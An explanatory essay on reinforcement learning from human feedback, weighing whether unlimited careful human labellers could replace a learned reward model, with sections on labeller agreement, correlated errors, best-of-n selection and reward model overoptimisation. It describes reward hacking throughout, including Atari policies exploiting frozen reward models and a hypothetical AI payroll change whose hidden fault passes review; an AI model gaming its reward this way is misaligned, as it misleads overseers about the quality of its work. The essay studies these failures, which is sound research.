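# Perfect human labellers as the reward signal for AI training, and human judgement as ground truth

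## How human judgements train an AI system, and the proposal to use nothing else

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of leading language models have relied on it heavily since. Usually, people judge only a small sample of a system's behaviour. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those judgements to predict how people would judge the rest, and the system trains on the predictions.

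A recurring proposal, which newcomers to the subject tend to think of early, is to leave out the reward model, which imitates human judgement, and hire a very large number of careful people to score the system directly. In a thread on a machine-learning course's forum, *Why build a rewards model in RLHF?*, one contributor wrote that direct human feedback "will always be better", only slower and more expensive. Whether that is right depends partly on how much damage the reward model does, and partly on the philosophical question of whether careful human judgement determines how good an outcome is or is only an assessment that can be wrong.

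### Policy, episode and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action it might take in a given situation. Each complete attempt is called an episode and receives a number called a reward. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, making behaviour that scored well more likely and behaviour that scored badly less likely.

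Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, but over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold. A line of code can compute this reward. Nobody knows how to write such a line for "a good summary" or "helpful advice", though people can often recognise these when they see them. RLHF is meant for such tasks.

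For a chatbot, an episode is usually short. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the answer gets one score. Episodes can also be longer. For example, a system might search the web and edit files for an hour before anyone looks at the result.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then learned from example answers how to respond to requests. Suppose they ask it to summarise a ten-page tenancy agreement, and it produces two summaries. Summary A is fluent and neatly laid out, but it omits a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent twice a year. Summary B is clumsier but includes the clause. A labeller reads both summaries, skims the agreement, and picks A.

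Labellers compare answers because this is easier than writing or scoring them. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. However, a comparison records only which answer was better, not whether either was good.

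The labeller's choice joins a dataset of many thousands of others, and developers fit the reward model to all of them. The reward model is typically a language model with its final stage altered so that it outputs a single number for any answer. What connects these numbers to the labellers' choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B, then

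P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A currently scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that labellers would choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

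Training adjusts the reward model to make its average penalty over the whole dataset as low as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the labeller chose A, so the penalty is about 0.20; if the labeller had chosen B, it would have been about 1.70. As the two scores move apart, the formula's predicted chance that the labeller will choose the lower-scored option shrinks towards zero, but people sometimes make mistakes even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues handled this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

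In the last stage the policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. No person needs to read these answers. Because the scores are only a stand-in for people's preferences, developers usually also penalise the policy for moving too far from where it started. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

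where the distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets how heavily it counts. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard one, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000, according to the RLHF Book.

### Why developers put a reward model in the middle

The original reason for not using human feedback directly as the reward was cost. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, were training policies to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. These policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people give feedback on all of it would have been, in their words, "prohibitively expensive". They estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. In other researchers' earlier experiments, the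 policy learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for Atari, and too expensive even for the simplest tasks they had in mind.

With a reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. The robotics tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500 each, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no ready-made reward function.

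This argument is not an objection to human judgement. Developers adopted the reward model as an affordable substitute for it, and someone with a much larger budget can reasonably propose going back to human judgement.

### What developers use now

Practice has since moved the other way, towards less human judgement per unit of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning for current general-purpose systems. One is RLHF. The other uses verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. Developers often use both in the same system. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, and in a final stage combined these with reward models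 for general preferences.

AI systems have also taken over much of the labelling. In *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course, Lambert writes that human data was the only source of reliable feedback when RLHF began, but that models of roughly GPT-4's ability could later do much of this work faster and more cheaply. People write the instructions for these AI judges. In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, and a model applies them when it criticises and compares answers. With rubrics, which Lambert describes as prompt-specific AI feedback, the criteria are written separately for each task. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, outlines a common division of labour in which people judge the hard or sensitive cases and AI judges do the high-volume work. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback behind the latest models is human.

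All of these methods still need some human judgement. People write the principles, choose the tests, and decide that passing the tests is what they want. But they make these judgements about rules once, and machines then apply the rules to millions of cases. Under the proposal to use human labellers for everything, people would judge the cases themselves.

### The proposal in two versions

"Let people provide the score" can mean two different things, and arguments about the proposal often slide from one to the other.

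In the reward version, the policy completes an episode, then labellers examine what it did and give it a score, which is the reward. They score every training episode, so no reward model is necessary. The score affects how the policy behaves in similar situations later, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the policy did during the episode.

In the utility version, people judge possible futures. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a planner uses these numbers to choose between plans before acting. For each plan, the planner multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose plan 1 has a 90% chance of an outcome that people score at 10 and a 10% chance of one that they score at −50. Its total is 9 − 5 = 4, so the planner picks plan 2, which is certain to bring an outcome worth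 5. If people had scored the bad outcome at −30, plan 1 would have totalled 6 and the planner would have picked it, so an error in judging something that has never happened can decide what the system does.

The utility version also requires far more judgements, since a planner has to consider many outcomes that never happen. One of the two participants in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* suggests getting round this by having people score descriptions of outcomes, taken from fiction or news reports, say, and building a reward model from the scores. The ratings never feed back into whatever wrote the descriptions, so nothing learns to write misleading ones. But the same participant then points out that an AI system trained on this reward model would learn to game it just as it would have gamed a person. For the utility version to work without a reward model,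 people would have to score every outcome the planner considers.

Both versions require people to express their judgement as a single number. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, one utility function can represent them all, and rational choice means maximising its expected value. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that labellers meet these conditions poorly, because their preferences drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Removing the reward model does not help with this, because labellers still have to produce the number.

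### Three gaps between a score and a good outcome

A reward model's scores can differ from the labels it learned from. In the tenancy example, perhaps the winning summaries tended to have tidy headings. The reward model may then give high scores to any summary with tidy headings, including ones that every labeller would reject, and a policy trained on those scores for long enough will learn to raise its score this way. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want.

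A reward model can fail even when its labels are perfect, as Christiano and colleagues found in the game of Pong. A program that knew the true game score supplied the labels in place of people, so none of them was mistaken, but it supplied them only at the beginning of training. Some of the resulting policies avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which produced endless volleys. Results were mixed when this kind of program supplied labels throughout training. Policies for Space Invaders and Breakout never did as well as policies trained on the true score, while on the robotics tasks 1,400 labels gave slightly better results than the true score did.

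Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* recalls deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and drifting towards lighter books as a result. The other participant maintains that an approximate measure does no harm as long as it is approximately right everywhere, and that the trouble comes from cases where it is far off. The reading example seems to fit that description, because page counts are a fair measure of reading among books of similar difficulty but a bad one once the reader can switch to easier books.

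Direct human reward removes the gap between the reward model and the labels by using the labels themselves as the reward. (A policy can still learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward, but that is a fault in the learning, not the reward.) The labels can still differ from informed judgement, meaning the judgement a person would reach with all the relevant facts and enough time. The labeller who picked summary A had not noticed the missing clause, and would have picked B given an hour and the full agreement. Direct human reward would train the policy on that mistake. Adding more similar labellers would not necessarily correct it, because if most people skim tenancy agreements, most of them will pick A.

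Finally, informed judgement may differ from what is good. Suppose a labeller reads every page, takes all the time needed, and gives top marks to advice on how the tenant can shift the rent increases onto a lodger who has no say in the matter. The labeller is missing no facts, yet many people would still call the judgement wrong. Whether they are entitled to depends on what "good" means. If a good outcome is simply one that fully informed people would endorse, then their verdict is the ground truth, and one could at most ask which informed people should count. If the goodness of an outcome is something people try to find out, like a distance or a date, then fully informed labellers can be mistaken about it, however many of them agree.

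## What a perfect labeller would be, and what a large number of them adds

People who propose perfect labellers rarely say what the labellers would be perfect at. They may mean that the labellers are careful and consistent, so they never skim and would give the same answer the same score next week. They may mean only that a labeller is available for every episode. Or they may mean that the labellers are experts in the task, know everything that happened during the episode, or are wise about what matters. A labeller can have any of these qualities without the others, and each would address a different problem with human labels.

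Suppose a company asks an AI system to make its payroll program faster. After forty minutes of work, the system submits a change that makes the program run in a tenth of the time. All the automatic tests pass, and a human reviewer approves the change. Part of the gain comes from looking up each employee's tax code once, at the start of the month, and reusing the stored copy. A separate service, which is not part of the review, corrects tax codes during the month, so anyone whose tax code changes after the lookup gets the wrong pay.

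If a labeller is available for every episode, people can give the reward directly, which removes the gap between a reward model's scores and the labels. This does not fix the payroll fault, because a person looked at that change and approved it.

Care and consistency bring the labels closer to informed judgement. Many labelling mistakes come from haste, like the missed rent clause in the tenancy agreement, which a careful reviewer would have caught because the fault was visible on the page. But the payroll change doesn't look wrong, because storing a copy is a normal way to speed up a program.

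An expert would do better, because an experienced payroll programmer knows that stored copies go out of date and would wonder whether tax codes can change mid-month. But she can't find out from the change and its tests alone. She can approve the change or reject it on suspicion, and if she rejects on suspicion, she will also reject a lot of sound work.

A reviewer informed of everything that happened would have the answer, for example because the AI system opened a log of last month's corrections while it was working. But someone who isn't a programmer could read that log without seeing why it matters. So it takes care, expertise and information together to close the gap between the labels and informed judgement, and the payroll fault can get through if any one of them is missing. (In the utility version of the proposal the reviewer would be judging a payday that hasn't happened yet, so being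 informed would mean knowing the future.)

Suppose the reviewer has all of this and sees that the fault will underpay about a dozen temporary staff each month. She still approves the program because its speed will save the company more than the complaints will cost. Like the labeller who was happy to see a lodger pay the rent increases, she has all the facts. Only wisdom about what matters could close this last gap, if it exists.

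### The labellers developers have hired

Real labellers fall well short of this, but people on an AI safety forum once argued heatedly about how far short. A critic of RLHF claimed that in practice it meant hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and having them think about each task for a few seconds. A researcher on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found, replied that this was mostly wrong. WebGPT's contractors were generally highly educated, had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. The researcher estimated that going beyond quick crowd work in these ways took about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the work on citations.

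The critic conceded that "seconds" should have been "minutes" but didn't think this changed much, since the labellers still had perhaps half an hour of training and a few minutes per judgement. The exchange describes practice before AI judges took over much of the labelling. Both sides seem to have had a point, since WebGPT's labelling was serious work but fell far short of having an expert spend a day on each answer.

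*WebGPT* (OpenAI, 2021) describes how labellers compared pairs of answers. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, usually with an undergraduate degree or higher, and the five most active supplied about half the data. It paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. In the full procedure, a labeller read a question and two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was, and then judged which answer was more useful overall. For most of the project, labellers had to complete the intermediate steps in only one comparison in ten. Training used only the final judgement and treated "much better" and "better" as the same.

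Two labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons, with half credit where one of them called a tie and the other didn't. It is easy to misread such a figure as accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p ≈ 0.84. However, p ≈ 0.16 solves the equation equally well, so the agreement rate alone can't tell good labellers from ones who are usually wrong. And if labellers tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree 73% of the time while being right less than 84% of the time.

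The instructions for WebGPT's labellers gave them at least one reason to make the same mistakes. OpenAI did not require them to research whether an answer was true, because this "would have been difficult and subjective". It asked them whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Careful labellers who followed the instructions would therefore all give good marks to a false claim with a respectable source.

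Experts don't necessarily agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists were calibrated on a shared rubric and then used it to rate 360 AI-written responses about mental health. Across the eight qualities they rated, reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean the ratings have almost nothing in common. The usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and some raters were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The researchers traced this to different clinical frameworks and concluded that larger pools of annotators can't resolve it. It seems more accurate to say that a thousand psychiatrists would produce a stable average, but that this average would be a compromise between schools of practice and might not be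 right.

The study had only three raters, so it is weak evidence about psychiatrists in general. Experts can also agree well on a narrower question. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 case notes and decided whether each held enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. Some of that agreement may come from lopsided labels, since two people who nearly always say "yes" will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. But the result suggests that developers can get more consistent labels by asking experts something more specific than how good a response is.

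### What a majority can do

The obvious remedy for imperfect labellers is to hire more of them. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. It assumes that each member has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

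For a group of n people the chance is

P(majority right) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If each labeller is right 60% of the time, three labellers have a correct majority about 65% of the time and eleven about 75%. With 101 labellers it is about 98%. This is the best argument for large numbers, because it means that mediocre labellers can make up an excellent panel.

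By the same formula, adding labellers makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. If each of the 101 labellers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Even intelligent, diligent people can do worse than a coin toss when something about the question draws them to the wrong answer, as the clean code and passing tests do in the payroll case.

A labeller's average accuracy can hide this. Suppose one software change in five has a hidden fault, and each reviewer correctly judges 90% of the ordinary changes and 40% of the faulty ones. A single reviewer is then right 80% of the time. A panel of 101 reviewers, voting independently and deciding by majority, gets practically all the ordinary changes right and about 2% of the faulty ones, or 80.4% overall. The panel is barely more accurate than one reviewer, and it catches far fewer of the hidden faults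 because the majority outvotes the reviewers who noticed them.

A very large workforce will also include people who are worse at the job. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are each right 60% of the time, and the majority decides, accuracy falls to about 79%. It would take around 40 independent reviewers at 60% to match the one good reviewer. For a specialised task, finding the right person can be more useful than finding many people.

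Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for panels, because learning from many episodes averages out some of the labelling errors. Suppose a good answer should earn 1 and a bad one 0, and each episode has a single labeller who is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Good answers will earn 0.6 on average and bad ones 0.4, so the policy will still learn to give good answers, but more slowly than with perfect labels. If labellers are right 40% of the time, the averages swap and the policy learns to give bad answers.

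### Errors that labellers share

So far, the labellers' errors have been independent, given the kind of change they are judging. Such errors are random. They differ between labellers and tend to cancel out in an average. Systematic errors are ones that labellers share and repeat. Most real labelling has both kinds, and a short calculation shows how adding labellers affects the combined error.

Let each labeller's rating be the true score plus an error with variance s², and let the errors of any two labellers have correlation r. When n errors are added together, the sum has variance n × s² from the individual errors, plus n(n − 1) × r × s² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average rating:

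variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is 0, this is s²/n, and enough labellers will bring it as close to zero as needed. If r is 0.2, adding labellers shrinks only the term containing n, and 0.2 × s² remains. Five independent labellers would have the same variance, so no number of labellers with a correlation of 0.2 can do better than that. Ten of them are worth about 3.6 independent labellers, and a hundred are worth about 4.8. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that sources with correlated errors together give only as much information as some smaller number of independent sources.

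A bias that all labellers share on every item is worse, because the variance formula leaves it out. Suppose labellers score answers out of ten with a typical error of 2 points, and all of them also give 1.5 points too many to any answer that sounds confident. Averaging the scores of a hundred labellers whose other errors are independent reduces the 2-point error to 0.2, but the 1.5-point bias remains, and a policy trained on these scores will learn to sound confident.

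Labellers' errors may not be independent even if the labellers never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that secret voting stops people from influencing each other, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same noisy room, and any of these can lead them to the same error. Labellers on one project also have the same manual and the same screen.

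In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) modify Condorcet's model so that jurors respond only to shared evidence. That evidence usually points to the truth but sometimes doesn't, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too, so the votes aren't independent in the sense Condorcet's result requires. Adding jurors removes the effect of individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but the majority's reliability can approach only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence points to the right verdict on 90% of software changes, and each reviewer interprets it correctly 60% of the time, then a majority of 101 reviewers reaches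 the right verdict about 88% of the time, and a majority of a million reaches it 90% of the time.

Recent measurements of these correlations come mostly from AI judges, which are easy to run in large numbers on questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from a shared tendency to answer "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items.

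Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on product data from online shops and found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though they still did better than any single judge. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.

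These numbers don't carry over directly to people. Human errors may well be less correlated than those of AI judges, because people's lives differ more than the text AI judges learn from. But even a modest correlation limits what extra labellers can add. At r = 0.1, which would be low by the standards of these studies, thousands of labellers are equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

### Which problems better labelling can fix

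Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address with better methods while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require a different method. They described the line between the two as soft. They defined RLHF as including a reward model, so direct human reward counts as a different method. It avoids the fundamental problems they attributed to reward models, but the problems they identified with human feedback itself mostly remain.

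They classed carelessness as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce it. That still seems right for random slips. But they also noted that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, as when the rules for acceptable text lead annotators to prefer evasive answers. More checking against the same rules won't fix that, though better rules might. They classed harmful biases among evaluators as tractable too, reasoning that developers can select and train people better. That looks optimistic given the psychiatrists, who had years of professional training and a calibrated rubric and still disagreed systematically.

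Casper and colleagues classified partial observability, where evaluators don't see everything relevant, as tractable, and of their classifications this one has probably held up worst. They reasoned that developers can show evaluators whatever the policy observed, though they granted that this may be hard to present in a form people can follow. An hour-long episode is harder to present that way than a single answer. In the payroll case, showing the reviewer what the AI system observed works only if the system opened the log of corrections. If it never did, the reviewer could study every step it took without learning that tax codes change mid-month.

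One fundamental problem with human feedback is the trade-off between its cost and its quality. The proposal for perfect labellers avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited budget, but more money doesn't solve the two other problems that matter most here. People can be misled, and they can't evaluate very difficult work well even with perfect information and plenty of time. If a task is beyond every human expert, a developer can't hire anyone to evaluate it well, whatever the budget. These two problems remain for people working without help, and it is disputed whether AI assistance changes this.

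## What a learned reward model gets wrong that its labellers do not

A policy trained on a reward model can perform badly for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, distinguished four reasons a policy might score poorly. They trained policies to play nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. Contractors made some of the comparisons, but a program with access to the game's score made most of them. The reward model might have fitted the labels poorly, or the policy might have failed to maximise the reward it received. When the labels came from humans, the labellers might also have made mistakes or rewarded something other than the score.

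| What goes wrong | Does direct human reward remove it? | Do labellers who never slip remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model fits the labels poorly | Yes, because there is no reward model | No |
| The policy fails to maximise its reward | No | No |
| Labellers choose the wrong clip | No | Yes |
| Labellers reward something other than the true goal | No | No |

The problem in the last row came up in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game. The human labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying. Ibarz and colleagues could call this a misalignment because they had decided in advance that the game's score was the true goal.

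A reward model can agree with nearly every label it has seen and still be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody has labelled. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models fitted the labels well. They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies did much worse than policies whose reward model had kept receiving labels. The new policies exploited loopholes in the frozen reward models, so the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed.

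### Choosing the best of many outputs

A rare error in a reward model can come to dominate training. Suppose that 1% of a system's answers are bad, and that the reward model makes only one kind of mistake, which is to score every bad answer above every good one. Just under 2% of random pairs contain one good answer and one bad one, so a developer who tests the model on random pairs will find that it agrees with perfect labellers about 98% of the time, which most developers would consider an excellent result.

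Now the developer uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A single bad answer among the n is enough to win, so

P(the chosen answer is bad) = 1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of a system's answers are bad but get a higher score from the reward model than any good answer, the chance that the top-scoring answer is bad is 1% with one answer, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The chance rises only because the top scorer is selected from more answers, since each answer is no more likely to be bad than before.

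Choosing from a few answers still helps. Suppose the good answers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bad answers' quality is 0. The average quality of the chosen answer is then the chance that none of the n answers is bad, multiplied by the average quality of the best of n good ones, or 0.99^n × n/(n + 1). This is about 0.50 for one answer, 0.82 for ten, 0.36 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the term "hacking threshold" for the point after which stronger selection stops improving true quality. In this example, the threshold is about ten answers.

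The curve can have other shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possibilities: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If the reward model in the example overrated bad answers only moderately, so that excellent answers still scored higher, choosing from a very large number of answers would be safe again. The outcome depends on which kind of answer gets the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and reports results on datasets with and without reward hacking.

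The calculation is the same whether the scores come from a machine or from people. Suppose 1% of the changes the AI system could submit to the payroll program use a stored copy of the tax codes that goes out of date. Every reviewer misses the fault and rates these changes above the sound ones because they run faster. If the company asks for 500 changes and keeps the one its reviewers like best, it will get a faulty one 99% of the time.

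### An experiment with a perfect labeller

To measure how much damage a reward model does by itself, researchers need labellers who are never wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated such labellers with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They treated the scores from this "gold" model as the truth and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

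They then optimised policies against the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score at each stage. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined what was good, so the labels were correct by definition. Any difference between the score a smaller model gave a policy and the policy's gold score had to come from the smaller model.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. Researchers call this reward model overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold score since the start. Then

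best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Both α and β are constants that the researchers estimated for each reward model. Roughly, α is how fast true quality improves early on, and β is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. (The second formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.)

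With best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root, d, is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when choosing from about 150 answers, drops to 0.75 at 22,000 and reaches zero at around 24 million. Beyond that, picking an answer at random would be better. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

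Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, so it matters that one of them also held on new data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They also asked why the gold score falls. Random noise in the reward model doesn't explain it. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normally distributed as well. If an answer scores some amount above average, the part of that amount which reflects real quality is on average

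variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Choosing higher-scoring answers then yields less improvement than expected, but it never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will end up writing answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Noise can also cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. *Tail Competition* cites a 2024 argument that errors then dominate among the highest-scoring answers, and that penalising distance from the starting policy can't remove them.

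Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More labels helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same labels four times made no difference. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy stopped training earlier on the same curve and did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

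The experiment is good evidence that perfect labels don't make a perfect reward model. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because the gold model and the models trained on it were all versions of GPT-3 and may share tendencies that people lack. It also can't measure the mismatch between labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues named as its main limitation.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

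Optimising too hard for labellers' preferences can make a model worse even without a separate reward network. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, developers leave out that network and adjust the policy directly, making it more likely to produce the answers that labellers preferred. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. Performance rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model, as it had for Gao and colleagues. When they allowed the policy to move a long way, it performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

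They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, so their ground truth was an AI judge's opinion. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d did about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in quality more strongly than they support the exact formula.

DPO does without a reward model and has much the same trouble, which matters for the proposal to do without reward models. The methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested still learn from a fixed set of labels and have to extrapolate to answers that nobody has compared. Direct human reward avoids this because people judge the policy's current answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished answers.

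How much optimisation a fixed set of labels can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is below log M, further optimisation pays off. Once K is above it, the labels are the limit, and pushing further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

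Because of the logarithm, adding labels improves quality very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper bound on the gain by about 41%, and doubling the bound from its level at a thousand would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues proved that the same bound holds for perfect and noisy labels, and when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the gain still followed the same kind of curve.

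The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise between answers. The formula still fitted the experimental results closely, although for the smallest reward models a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. The experiments have not yet covered human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

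Developers can also make a reward model harder to exploit without collecting more labels. One approach, pessimism, is to trust a high score less when the reward model has little basis for it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that ordinary best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and gives a pessimistic method whose results don't deteriorate as n grows. Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. An argument for direct human reward therefore has to compare it with these better reward models, not just with a naive one.

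### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied mathematically whether a low average error guarantees a good policy, and Lukas Fluri summarises the results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measured a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.

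If every possible behaviour has some probability in the training data, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But how low the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest behaviour, and a language model can produce so many different answers that some are bound to be extraordinarily rare. Developers couldn't train a reward model to the required accuracy in any reasonable time.

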